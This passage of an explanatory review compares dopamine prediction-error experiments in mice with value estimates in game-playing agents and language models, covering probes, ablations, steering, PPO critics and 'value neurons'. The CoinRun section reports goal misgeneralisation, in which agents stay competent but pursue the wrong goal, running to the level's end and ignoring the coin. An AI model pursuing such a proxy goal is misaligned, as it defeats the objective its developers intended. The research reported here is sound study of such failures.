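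Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice where the two theories made different predictions, and judged that every result favoured their own theory. Here are six of their comparisons.

| What the experimenters did | What TD error should do | What dopamine did |
|---|---|---|
| Gave untrained mice sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average | Shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar | Grew |
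| Compared rewards that followed short and long waits | Be larger after short waits | Was larger after long waits |
| Permanently lengthened the delay from cue to reward from 3 to 9 seconds | Shrink at the cue and dip at 3 seconds | Showed no significant change at the cue and no dip |
| Stopped giving the reward | Fall to zero at the cue as the mice stop licking | Stayed above zero well after they stopped |
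| Repeated the cue while the mouse was waiting for a reward | Be negative at the repeated cue | Was smaller but positive |
| Trained mice on two cues in a row, silencing dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward | Be strongly negative at the first cue, with no learning | Became positive at the first cue, and every mouse learned |

These predictions depend on what counts as a state. A critic that restarts its clock at each cue will have a negative error at the repeated cue, because it no longer predicts the first reward. A critic with a state for "two rewards on the way" would have a positive error. Jeong and colleagues accept that they can't rule out every choice of states, and describe their results as evidence against TD learning with the conventional states. They also acknowledge that this flexibility makes TD learning hard to falsify.

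Defenders of TD error have responded by assuming that the animal tracks *belief states*, which are probabilities of being in each possible situation. Starkweather and Uchida describe a task in which a reward arrived between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds after a cue on 90% of trials, and not at all on the rest. Dopamine responses were largest for the latest rewards. In a simplified version with nine equally likely arrival times and a reward of 1, the chance that the reward is still coming starts at 90% and falls to 50% if eight of the times pass without a reward. The TD error is therefore 0.1 for the earliest reward and 0.5 for the latest.

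Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) challenged the backward-looking theory in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They gave mice extra rewards besides those that followed a cue. Licking and dopamine responses to the original cue both decreased if the extra rewards came without warning, but not if another cue preceded them. If there were as many extra rewards as original ones, the original cue would precede half of all rewards in either case, so a mouse that tracked only this proportion should respond to the cue equally in both. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the results as support for TD errors based on belief states.

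*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disputes this, arguing that the mice may have treated the two cues as alike. If so, a cue would still have preceded every reward when a second cue announced the extra rewards, which would protect the original association. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* adds evidence that the amount animals learn from each reward grows in proportion to the time between rewards. The backward-looking theory predicts this, but a model that learns by a fixed fraction on every trial does not.

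By contrast, The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes an October 2025 preprint in which Naoshige Uchida's team traced the prediction-error calculation to a circuit of just two types of neurons in mice. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) take a position in between in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, where they consider the original prediction-error theory probably too simple. Signed surprise about reward remains the best single description of the recordings by Schultz and by Kim, but the experiments since 2022 have not settled how widely it applies.

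### An error or a learning rate?

In the TD update, the error δ sets the direction of learning and the step size α sets how much the agent learns from it. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) argues that dopamine normally acts like α. In the paper's model, the animal adjusts its policy directly to collect rewards faster, and dopamine controls the size of each adjustment.

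In one experiment, thirsty mice heard a tone and received sweetened water shortly afterwards. As the mice learned, they began to lick before the water arrived. The experimenters used light to roughly double the natural dopamine response to the water. For one group, they did this only on trials when the mouse had already licked, and for another, only on trials when it had not.

The mice that got extra dopamine after licking ended up licking less in advance of the water than the mice that got it after not licking. If dopamine were a positive error, the result should have been the opposite, because the extra dopamine would have encouraged whatever the mouse had just done. In the model, extra dopamine raises the learning rate. A mouse that is already licking can hardly collect the water faster than expected, so its errors on those trials tend to be negative, and a higher learning rate makes it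 learn more from them.

Much stronger and longer stimulation after licking had the opposite effect, making mice lick more. Strength also mattered when the experimenters paired stimulation with a new flash of light. In ten mice that received stimulation at 1.4 times the natural response to a reward, the flash still produced no dopamine response after five daily sessions. It did produce one in seven mice that received stimulation at 5.5 times the natural response. Stimulation far outside the normal range can therefore make a signal look like an error even if it doesn't normally act as one.

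In trained mice, a larger dopamine response to the tone went with more licking. But when the experimenters artificially increased this response, licking on that trial stayed at 2.3 licks per second, so the response was correlated with licking but did not drive it. However, *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* argues from experiments with extra rewards that licking follows dopamine more closely than value, and the preprint *Mesolimbic dopamine encodes reward prediction errors independent of learning rates* (2024) disputes the learning-rate theory.

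### The same tests in artificial networks

An artificial agent is easier to study than a mouse in some ways. A researcher can save a situation, run the agent from it thousands of times and average the returns, which closely estimates the true value. In a mouse, value has to be inferred from behavior such as licking. The researcher can also copy the network and record every unit. But researchers know of no equivalent of dopamine neurons to start with, so they have to search the whole network. If they test 10,000 units with a method that gives a false positive 1% of the time, about 100 will seem to track value by chance, even if none do. Units chosen using one set of situations therefore need to be tested on another.

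Most of the six manipulations are simple to carry out. In a game, the researcher can move the character closer to the goal, as Kim and colleagues did with mice, or replace a coin with a gem worth the same. With a language model, the researcher can state in the prompt that a prize has become worthless. But if the weights are fixed, omitting a reward can't produce surprise unless the omission shows on the screen or in the text.

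| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activity contains information about the quantity | Whether the network uses the information | New situations, shuffled labels, a text-only baseline |
| Ablation | The network needs the activity for a task | What the activity represents | Random units with matched activity, an unrelated task |
| Steering | Adding to the activity changes behaviour in a particular direction | Whether the activity works this way normally | Random directions of matched size, an unrelated task |
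| Retraining with swapped rewards | The activity follows the reward and not the cue's appearance | Whether it represents value or preference | The same amount of training without the swap |

### Probes

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the network's activity by a weight and adds up the results to predict, for example, the value of a situation. With 4,096 numbers per situation and only 1,000 situations, such a probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so its accuracy on the data used to fit it doesn't show what the network represents. A useful comparison is to fit a second probe to shuffled labels and test both probes on new situations.

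A language model's activity also reflects the words it has just read. If the text includes "this is going badly", a probe can predict failure from the tone alone. To check for this, the probe can be compared with a text-only baseline, a separate predictor that uses the words but not the network's activity. If the baseline explains 60% of the variation in success and the probe explains 62%, the probe is weak evidence that the model estimates its chance of success. The model could still have such an estimate, because any estimate would have to come from the text anyway.

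A stronger test is to fit the probe once and then change the situation. If the probe measures value, its output should stay the same when a reward is replaced by a different one of equal value, and should persist when the agent expects everything that happens. A probe that passes may still be picking up information that the network never uses, so the researcher also has to intervene on the network.

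### Ablation

The simplest ablation sets some units to zero, but zero may be an abnormal activity level for them. If a unit's activity is normally between 8 and 10, setting it to zero changes it far more than any real situation would. The rest of the network then receives input unlike any in its training, and performance may collapse for reasons unrelated to value. Setting the unit to its average of 9 removes the information in its variation with less disturbance to the network.

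Suppose that ablating 50 units lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 60%. The researcher should also ablate 50 random units with a similar average and range of activity. If ablating the random units lowers success to 61%, the chosen units matter about as much as any others. If it lowers success only to 88%, the researcher should then test the effect of ablating the chosen units on an unrelated task, such as grammar for a language model. A large drop there would suggest general damage.

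An ablation with no effect is inconclusive, because another part of the network may hold the same information. Even a clear drop in the agent's success rate doesn't identify what the units represented, since removing a value estimate, a record of the agent's position or a plan could each cause the same drop.

### Steering

Steering tests which way an effect goes. The researcher finds a direction in the network's activity, often with a probe, and adds a multiple of it while the network runs. If the direction represents value, the size of the effect should also be predictable. The earlier agent, which chose with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), picked A about 95% of the time when the Q-values were 4 for A and 1 for B. Adding 3 to B's value should lower this to 50%, and adding 6 should lower it to about 5%. Adding 3 to both values should not change the choice, so the researcher has to steer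 the activity for one option at a time.

Activity that only records a decision should not affect that decision. A TD error may not affect the current choice either, because it is used for learning. So if the activity has no effect on the current choice, that is evidence against it representing value, but not against it representing a TD error.

The experiments by Coddington and colleagues are a reason to choose the strength of steering carefully. If activity along the chosen direction normally varies by about 2 units, adding 1 or 2 keeps it close to its normal range, but adding 40 does not. The researcher should test several strengths and check that a small push has a small effect and that pushing the other way reverses it. Pushing by the same amount in random directions shows how much any disturbance of that size changes behaviour. Testing the agent on an unrelated task shows whether steering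 has made it favour B or just made it worse at everything.

### Retraining with swapped rewards

Cue A is blue and cue B is red, as before. A researcher can continue training a trained agent with average rewards of 4 for red and 1 for blue. Activity that represents value should shift to red, while activity that represents colour should not. A second copy of the agent should get the same amount of extra training with the original rewards, because training can change a network's activity even if the rewards stay the same.

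It is better to fit the probe on other cues whose rewards never change, and then apply it to red and blue, than to fit a new probe after the swap. A new probe may find value in a different place without showing what the original activity represents. If the first probe fails on red and blue, the result is ambiguous, because the network's value estimate may have moved to a direction the probe doesn't measure.

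The swap also changes which cue the agent chooses, so a signal that moves to red could represent either value or preference. Freezing the policy and retraining only the critic, as in the earlier example, can separate the two if the critic and the policy are separate networks. If they share weights, retraining the critic can also change the agent's choices.

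## What do the value estimates of game-playing agents respond to?

A critic learns to forecast return in the situations that occur in training. If a cue on the screen always accompanies reward in those situations, forecasts based on the cue can be as accurate as forecasts based on whatever earns the reward. Researchers can compare the forecasts with measured returns, or change the situation so that the cue and the reward no longer occur together.

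### How far off are trained critics?

An early test of this kind, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), examined the critics of agents learning to control simulated walking robots. Some agents used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor–critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and others used a closely related method. Both methods train the critic to match a target, which is its own previous estimate plus an estimate of the advantage. On new data from one of the robots, the critics matched this target closely but were about 50% off the true returns. As with small TD errors, a close match doesn't guarantee accurate values, because the target includes the critic's own earlier estimate.

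The critics were still useful as baselines. Agents trained without a baseline earned just over a tenth as much reward. A baseline only has to make the policy's updates less noisy, and a rough estimate of value can do that. These results support reading the critic's output as value only in a loose sense.

### Critics for language models

A critic's accuracy is easier to check when the agent is a language model, because a researcher can restart the model from any point in an unfinished answer. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this with models learning to solve maths problems. Each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of an unfinished answer is therefore the probability that the model will get it right. The critic here is a separate network, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the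 language model has its own internal estimate of value.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, Kazemnejad and colleagues generated 256 continuations from each step and used the proportion of correct answers as the true value. PPO's critic came within 0.05 of this value at most 65% of the time. When it had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of an answer. The researchers suspect that the critic had memorised early steps, which vary less.

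The same critics had scored well, between 0.7 and 0.9, on explained variance, a standard measure of fit. A critic could score well on this measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it couldn't tell a good step from a bad one. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a similar pattern. During training, their critic got better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but its estimates varied less within each answer, even where the true chance of success changed sharply. They call this *value flattening*.

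They attribute it partly to the training target. The reward comes only at the end, so the critic is trained towards the same number, R, at every token. If v is the estimate at a token and v̄ is its average over the answer, then

average of (v − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of v

Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, and the critic's estimate is 0.2 for the first half and 0.8 for the second. The average squared error is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34, whereas a constant estimate of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. A single answer can therefore push the critic towards flat estimates even if the uneven ones are right. But the true values give the lowest error averaged over all possible answers, so this can't be the whole explanation. The other factor they identify is that neighbouring tokens have almost the same preceding text, so training on all of them repeats nearly the same update.

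Training the critic on only three well-separated points per answer reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on the position in the answer, and the language models also improved. Flattening also occurs outside language. In FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

Many developers have responded by removing the critic. *GRPO-λ* (2025) notes that developers often initialise a language model's critic from a reward model, which wasn't trained to predict the policy's return. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares whole answers to the same prompt, so it needs no critic, but it treats every token in an answer alike. VinePPO estimates the value of each step separately by averaging the results of nine new continuations. This made each update up to five times slower, but the models reached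 PPO's best accuracy in one-third to two-thirds of the time PPO took.

Several 2026 methods use critics again. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses a generative critic, which produces text to reach its estimate. On AIME24, a set of competition problems unlike its training data, this critic's squared error was less than half that of a standard critic. *S3AC* (2026) includes actor–critic training of a model with 397 billion parameters. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses a frozen critic's scores as the reward. In tests on maths problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, this matched or beat PPO with the real reward, depending on whether the scores were rounded to 0 or 1. Critics' estimates can therefore contain substantial information about whether a whole answer will succeed, which supports the value interpretation at that level, but the evidence is weaker for individual steps.

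### Tracing an estimate to objects on the screen

Accuracy alone doesn't show what a value estimate is based on. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level. The estimate and the policy come from one network and share every layer except the last.

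They used a method called *attribution* to find which parts of the picture affected the estimate. They increased the activity of a middle layer from zero to its actual level and added up how much each part changed the estimate along the way. They then grouped the layer's channels into a few features, several of which matched types of object. Coins usually raised the estimate, while enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it.

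They also looked for large surprises about reward, moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. At one of these, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature, and the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame. At another, the crouching character itself activated the buzzsaw feature, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Both mistakes changed the estimate in the direction that the real object would have, and both occurred naturally, without the copying experiment that would usually be used to induce them.

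Hilton and colleagues then edited the network's weights so that the next layer no longer received the buzzsaw feature. In a separate edit, they did the same for the feature for enemies moving left. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each network failed, broken down by what the character hit.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
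| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The failures were specific to the feature removed, so general damage to the network can't explain them. Collisions with right-moving enemies also rose after the second edit, but this may be because enemies can change direction. The buzzsaw edit had only about 39% of the effect of making buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

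The edits show that the agent used the buzzsaw feature to avoid buzzsaws, but not that it consulted its value estimate, because the edited layer feeds both outputs. The evidence for value comes from the attributions and from the two mistaken detections, in which the estimate rose with good news and fell with bad news.

The variety of the training levels also affected which features the critic used. When Hilton and colleagues trained a network on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level and depended on irrelevant background objects. They think the network had memorised how many steps were left. Networks trained this way completed more than 99.9% of their training levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones.

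### What happens when the coin moves?

Even with 100,000 random levels, some cues always occur together. In CoinRun, for example, the coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, a network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Hilton and colleagues used this example to explain why some attributions had an unexpected sign.

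*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separated the two cues by training an agent with the coin in its usual place and then testing it with the coin at random locations. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and even this small difference may have come from avoiding hazards better.

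They then tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. A critic that tracked true value should have given lower estimates when there was no coin. This critic's output corresponds to value in ordinary levels, but the experiment suggests that it responds to the end of the level.

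The policy had learned something different from the critic. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually is. But the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. If the critic's output represented the agent's preference, the agent should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. The two can disagree because a PPO agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions, and neither output had been trained on positions beyond the wall. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes a similar case where the same features make an action more likely but lower the estimated return.

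Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues tested the agents' preferences directly. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Another agent got rewards for opening chests, which required keys, but not for collecting the keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

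More varied training can prevent these mistakes. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could also find them elsewhere. But according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), randomising the training levels can still leave an agent with the wrong goal. Methods that concentrate on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return were more robust.

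### A critic that takes the rules into account

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) describes a more recent critic that passed harder tests. It belonged to a PPO agent playing Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a tool or collecting a diamond. It also gains 0.1 points when its health goes up and loses 0.1 when its health goes down. The researchers edited one part of a game state at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate changed.

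A diamond is valuable to the agent only if it has an iron pickaxe to mine it. If the critic had merely associated diamonds with reward, adding a diamond should have raised its estimate with or without the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for four versions of each state: with both items, with only the diamond, with only the pickaxe, and with neither. They excluded states in which the agent could have made the missing pickaxe. The version with both items had the highest estimate in 95.61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if the order were random. For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%. The estimate was also higher for a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for a reward, than for an unripe one in 99.31% of cases.

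These results support the view that the estimates represent value, rather than simply responding to objects that accompany reward. So does the result for water, which usually raised the estimate most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. But the tests check only the order of the estimates. A stricter test would run the agent many times from each edited state and compare its average return with the estimate.

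The critic also used the agent's inventory as a shortcut for estimating future reward. Each achievement earns a point only once, so an agent that has done more has less left to gain. The agent has no memory, but its inventory shows roughly how far it has got. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late states, the late inventory lowered the estimate for both states in 89.1% of pairs. This shortcut is sensible in normal play, but it could make the estimate too low if an agent were given tools it hadn't made, since the points for making them would still be available.

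The estimate often became negative late in an episode. The agent loses points as its health declines from starvation, but falling into lava ends the episode without a penalty, and 69.0% of the 10,000 test episodes ended in lava. Just before the agent entered the lava, the estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases, and in 99.2% food, water or energy was nearly exhausted. Naderi and colleagues call states with negative estimates "depressed", but a mood isn't needed to explain the behaviour. The zero point matters here because the agent can end the episode, like the agent in the earlier example that leaves when it loses a point at each step. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped entering the lava and became much better at the two hardest achievements.

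### Moving the cheese inside a network

Activity in an agent's network can guide its choices without being an estimate of how good they are. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

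The agent's choice was partly predictable from three distances. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, a model using these distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it, which suggests that the agent responded to cheese that looked close.

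Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 in a layer about halfway through the network, that were active at the location of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes diverged changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, although moving the actual cheese worked better.

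They also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze and calculated the difference. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the difference represented how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to head there. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it seems to represent that cheese is at a location. The agent's preference for going there depends on how later layers use this information. The study gives no evidence that the channels represent value, because the cheese was always worth the same.

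An agent's internal activity may also represent a plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes and interventions to study internal plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. A plan can predict an agent's choices without containing an estimate of the return.

### Agents that receive past rewards as input

Unlike the networks described so far, the one in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) received its rewards as input. At each step it took in the current observation, its last action and its last reward, and produced an action and a value estimate. It was recurrent, meaning its activity at one step carried over to the next. The researchers trained it on many versions of a task with two options, each with a different chance of a reward, and then froze its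 weights. It could still learn which option was better in a new version, because its activity kept a record of recent rewards.

Individual units tracked the last action, the last reward and the current value, and many tracked the upcoming action even more strongly. This mixture makes it hard to give the whole network a single interpretation. In a task where the chances of reward changed at different rates, about 37% of the units tracked how changeable the rewards were. Inhibiting the two units that tracked this most strongly made the network learn more slowly. These units seem to represent something closer to a learning rate than to a prediction error.

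The researchers calculated the brain-like prediction errors the study is known for from the rewards and the network's value output, rather than finding them in individual units. In one task, the rewarded target occasionally switched between left and right. After a switch, a single outcome at one target changed the prediction error when the other target next appeared, so the network had updated the other target's value without trying it again. Monkeys' dopamine responses suggest that they do the same.

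A second task had two stages. Each first choice usually led to one of two states and occasionally to the other, and each state had its own changing chance of a reward. When a rare transition led to a reward, the network switched to the other choice next time, as an agent using a model of the task would, because that choice usually led to the rewarded state. The network's prediction errors also matched those of an algorithm that used a model of the task (r² = 0.89). They had almost no relationship with the prediction errors of an algorithm that learned only from the rewards that followed each action. This analysis used one of eight trained networks. The results support interpreting the network's output as value, since the estimate changed appropriately with new evidence while the weights stayed fixed.

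In a final version, Wang and colleagues gave the policy the prediction error as input instead of the reward. They then artificially raised or lowered this input to imitate an experiment in which other researchers had stimulated or blocked dopamine in animals choosing between levers. The network's choices shifted as the animals' had, although its weights didn't change. Signed surprise about reward can therefore influence an agent's next choices without further training, if the policy receives it as input.

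## Do language models carry value estimates and prediction errors?

A language model's critic is usually a separate network, so researchers have also looked for an estimate of value in the language model's own activations. They have found good evidence of a signal that resembles confidence in the current attempt, and weaker evidence of prediction errors.

### What value means for an unfinished answer

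The value of an unfinished answer is the chance that the model will complete it correctly. If 60 of 100 completions of a maths answer succeed, the value is about 0.6. A stronger model might finish the same text correctly 90 times, so the value depends on the model as well as the text. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses the term "expected success rate" for this chance before the answer begins. It distinguishes this rate from the single success or failure that results when a fixed rule picks the answer.

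Suppose the next sentence contains a sign error, and only 10 of 100 completions now succeed. The value estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so the TD error is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The current text and the added sentence fully determine the next state, so a TD error calculated from exact values equals the sentence's advantage.

Surprise about the text is different from surprise about the result. A rare synonym can be very improbable without changing the result, and a sign error that the model often makes can ruin the answer despite being fairly probable. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) looks in hidden activity for surprise about the text, measured as the surprisal of each token.

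### A value probe and its most important units

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that a small number of units in each layer contain enough information to predict success. For each token, a layer outputs a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a unit is one position in that list. Many of the experiments used Qwen2.5 models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

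They used TD learning to train a probe, a two-layer network that turns a hidden state into one number. The probe learned from token to token, with a reward only at the end of the answer. They then tested it at the end of the question, before the model began its answer.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a question the model goes on to answer correctly gets a higher score than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. To find the most important units, they ranked the probe's inputs by the total size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones without retraining. The AUC stayed roughly level, and sometimes rose slightly, even after they removed 99% of the inputs. They call the remaining units "value neurons".

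The same pattern appeared in Llama, Phi and Gemma models, and on science, coding and instruction-following tasks. This pattern shows that a few units are enough to make the prediction, but not that the other units lack the information. If 100 units all carried the same estimate, a probe could use ten of them without the rest.

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to create the units. Xu and colleagues compared the base version of a 7-billion-parameter model with two versions that different developers had trained on rewards. About 44% of the units in the base model's top 1% were also in the top 1% after training, versus 1% expected by chance.

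### Is the probe reading more than difficulty?

Before the answer begins, value is how easy the question is for this model. A probe could therefore score well by picking up any feature that correlates with difficulty, such as the length of the question. Across four small models and two sets of questions, the value units had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone and 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. For the smallest model, length was a better predictor than the value units on both sets.

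Xu and colleagues used the best pruning setting for their own probe, which may have helped it a little. They also held out only a fifth of the questions for testing, about 100 of the 500 maths problems in MATH500, so a gap of 0.05 in any one comparison could easily be chance. A probe trained on MATH500 also worked on an easier set, GSM8K, but again it did only slightly better than question length (0.69 against 0.66).

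*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar overlap in models that run the same layers repeatedly. Hidden states alone predicted success about as well (AUC 0.683) as question features and token probabilities together (0.681). Adding hidden states to the question features improved the prediction by about 0.05, which was classed as unresolved under criteria set before the study.

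Even accurate information about difficulty may have no effect on a model's behavior. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a probe could read difficulty from every layer of a Qwen model. Pushing the model's activity along the probe's direction changed the probe's reading of later layers, but not the length of the model's reasoning.

A stricter test is whether the estimate rises and falls within one answer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) restarted two Qwen3 models from many points in their wrong answers to find the step after which success became unlikely. They then tried to locate that step from the hidden states. No single probe did better than a rule that always guessed a fixed proportion of the way through the answer. One probe, trained on the measured success rates, had a larger average error than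 predicting zero every time would have had. Zero is a reasonable guess here because all of these answers ended up wrong, but a good estimate of value should still beat it.

The results also depended on how the probe was trained. One test on the 8-billion-parameter model compared wrong answers that had become hopeless with wrong answers that the model could still have rescued. Value should be lower for the hopeless ones. A probe trained on final correctness scored the hopeless answer higher in 76% of pairs, while a probe trained on success rates did so in 40%. Both probes read the same hidden states, so neither ordering can simply be taken as the model's own estimate.

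Subhnil and colleagues leave open the possibility that the information is there. They estimated each success rate from only 4 to 16 restarts, and they read the final step's activity from too early a position in about half of the answers. An average of five probes did beat the length rule in one of two versions of the test.

### Removing the value units

To test whether a 7-billion-parameter model uses the units, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the units in one layer to zero while the model solved MATH500 problems. The model's normal accuracy was 75.2%.

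| Layer | Accuracy without the top 1% of value units | Accuracy without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Removing the value units left the model's recall of facts nearly unchanged, so the model had not simply stopped working. But a factual answer takes only a few words, while a maths answer may take hundreds, so small errors have more chance to accumulate. If the damage gave each token a 0.5% chance of making the answer wrong, a 5-token answer would avoid this about 98% of the time, and a 500-token answer only about 8% of the time.

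The drop in accuracy to 1.2% is also hard to explain if the units contain only an estimate of success. A game-playing agent can act without its critic, and a language model without that estimate should still be able to do some of the maths, though it might check its work too rarely or stop too soon. The size of the drop suggests that the units in layer 5 also carry information needed for the calculations.

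Xu and colleagues acknowledge that unusually large activity in these units could confound the result, and that the probe might select different units if it were trained on different answers. To check whether zeroing any unusual units would have the same effect, they zeroed four other groups that earlier research had singled out, such as units with massive activations. In layer 2, zeroing the most harmful of these groups lowered MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, while zeroing the value units lowered it to 37.0%. This makes large activity a less likely explanation, but the test didn't compare the value units with others whose activity was equally large. The researchers thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't give its results.

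They leave steering to future work. The ablations show that the units matter for maths, but not that raising the estimate makes a model behave as if its prospects were better.

### "Dopamine neurons" and surprising text

Xu and colleagues also looked for units that track prediction errors. At each paragraph break, they had the model complete its answer repeatedly and estimated its chance of success. They used the change in this estimate from one break to the next as the TD error. They then trained a smaller probe to predict this change from the average activity during the paragraph, pruned it as before, and called the remaining units "dopamine neurons".

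They kept only changes larger than 0.3 in either direction. A paragraph that raised the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8 would count, but one that raised it from 0.5 to 0.7 would not. Small changes are hard to measure from a limited number of completions, which is a reason to drop them. But dropping them leaves mostly clear improvements and clear mistakes, and a probe can do fairly well by telling these apart without tracking the size of the change. Even so, for the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged only 0.28 across layers, and 0.15 when the threshold was 0.1.

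The calculation doesn't use the model's own forecast, because both success rates come from repeated completions. Activity that tracks the change in success rate could therefore represent an error in the model's forecast, or just the fact that the model has written a good or bad step.

For example, the activity of unit 1517 in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step in a problem it had seemed unlikely to solve, and dipped when the model made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. Zeroing the top 20% of value units in earlier layers changed this unit's activity much more than zeroing a random 20%. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that value units are connected to units like this one, but they show the effect for only one unit, and zeroing a fifth of a layer could disturb many things besides value.

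A more useful test checked whether the probe could guide a model's reasoning. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four continuations, and the researchers kept the one scored highest by the method being tested. The table shows average accuracy on MATH500 across three models.

| How the continuation was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Dopamine" probe | 72.3% |
| Model's own estimate that the continuation is correct | 67.3% |
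| Lowest token probability in the continuation | 66.2% |
| Random choice | 66.1% |
| Average token probability | 64.2% |

Choosing the least surprising text was no better than choosing at random. A probe that measured only surprise about text should have done no better, but this one did, so it must contain other information about success. The comparison is less informative about what the model itself represents, because the researchers trained the probe on success rates and used the layer where it worked best, whereas the token-probability scores had no training on correctness. A predictor trained on the text alone would have been a fairer baseline.

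### Prediction errors in a model that learns from its prompt

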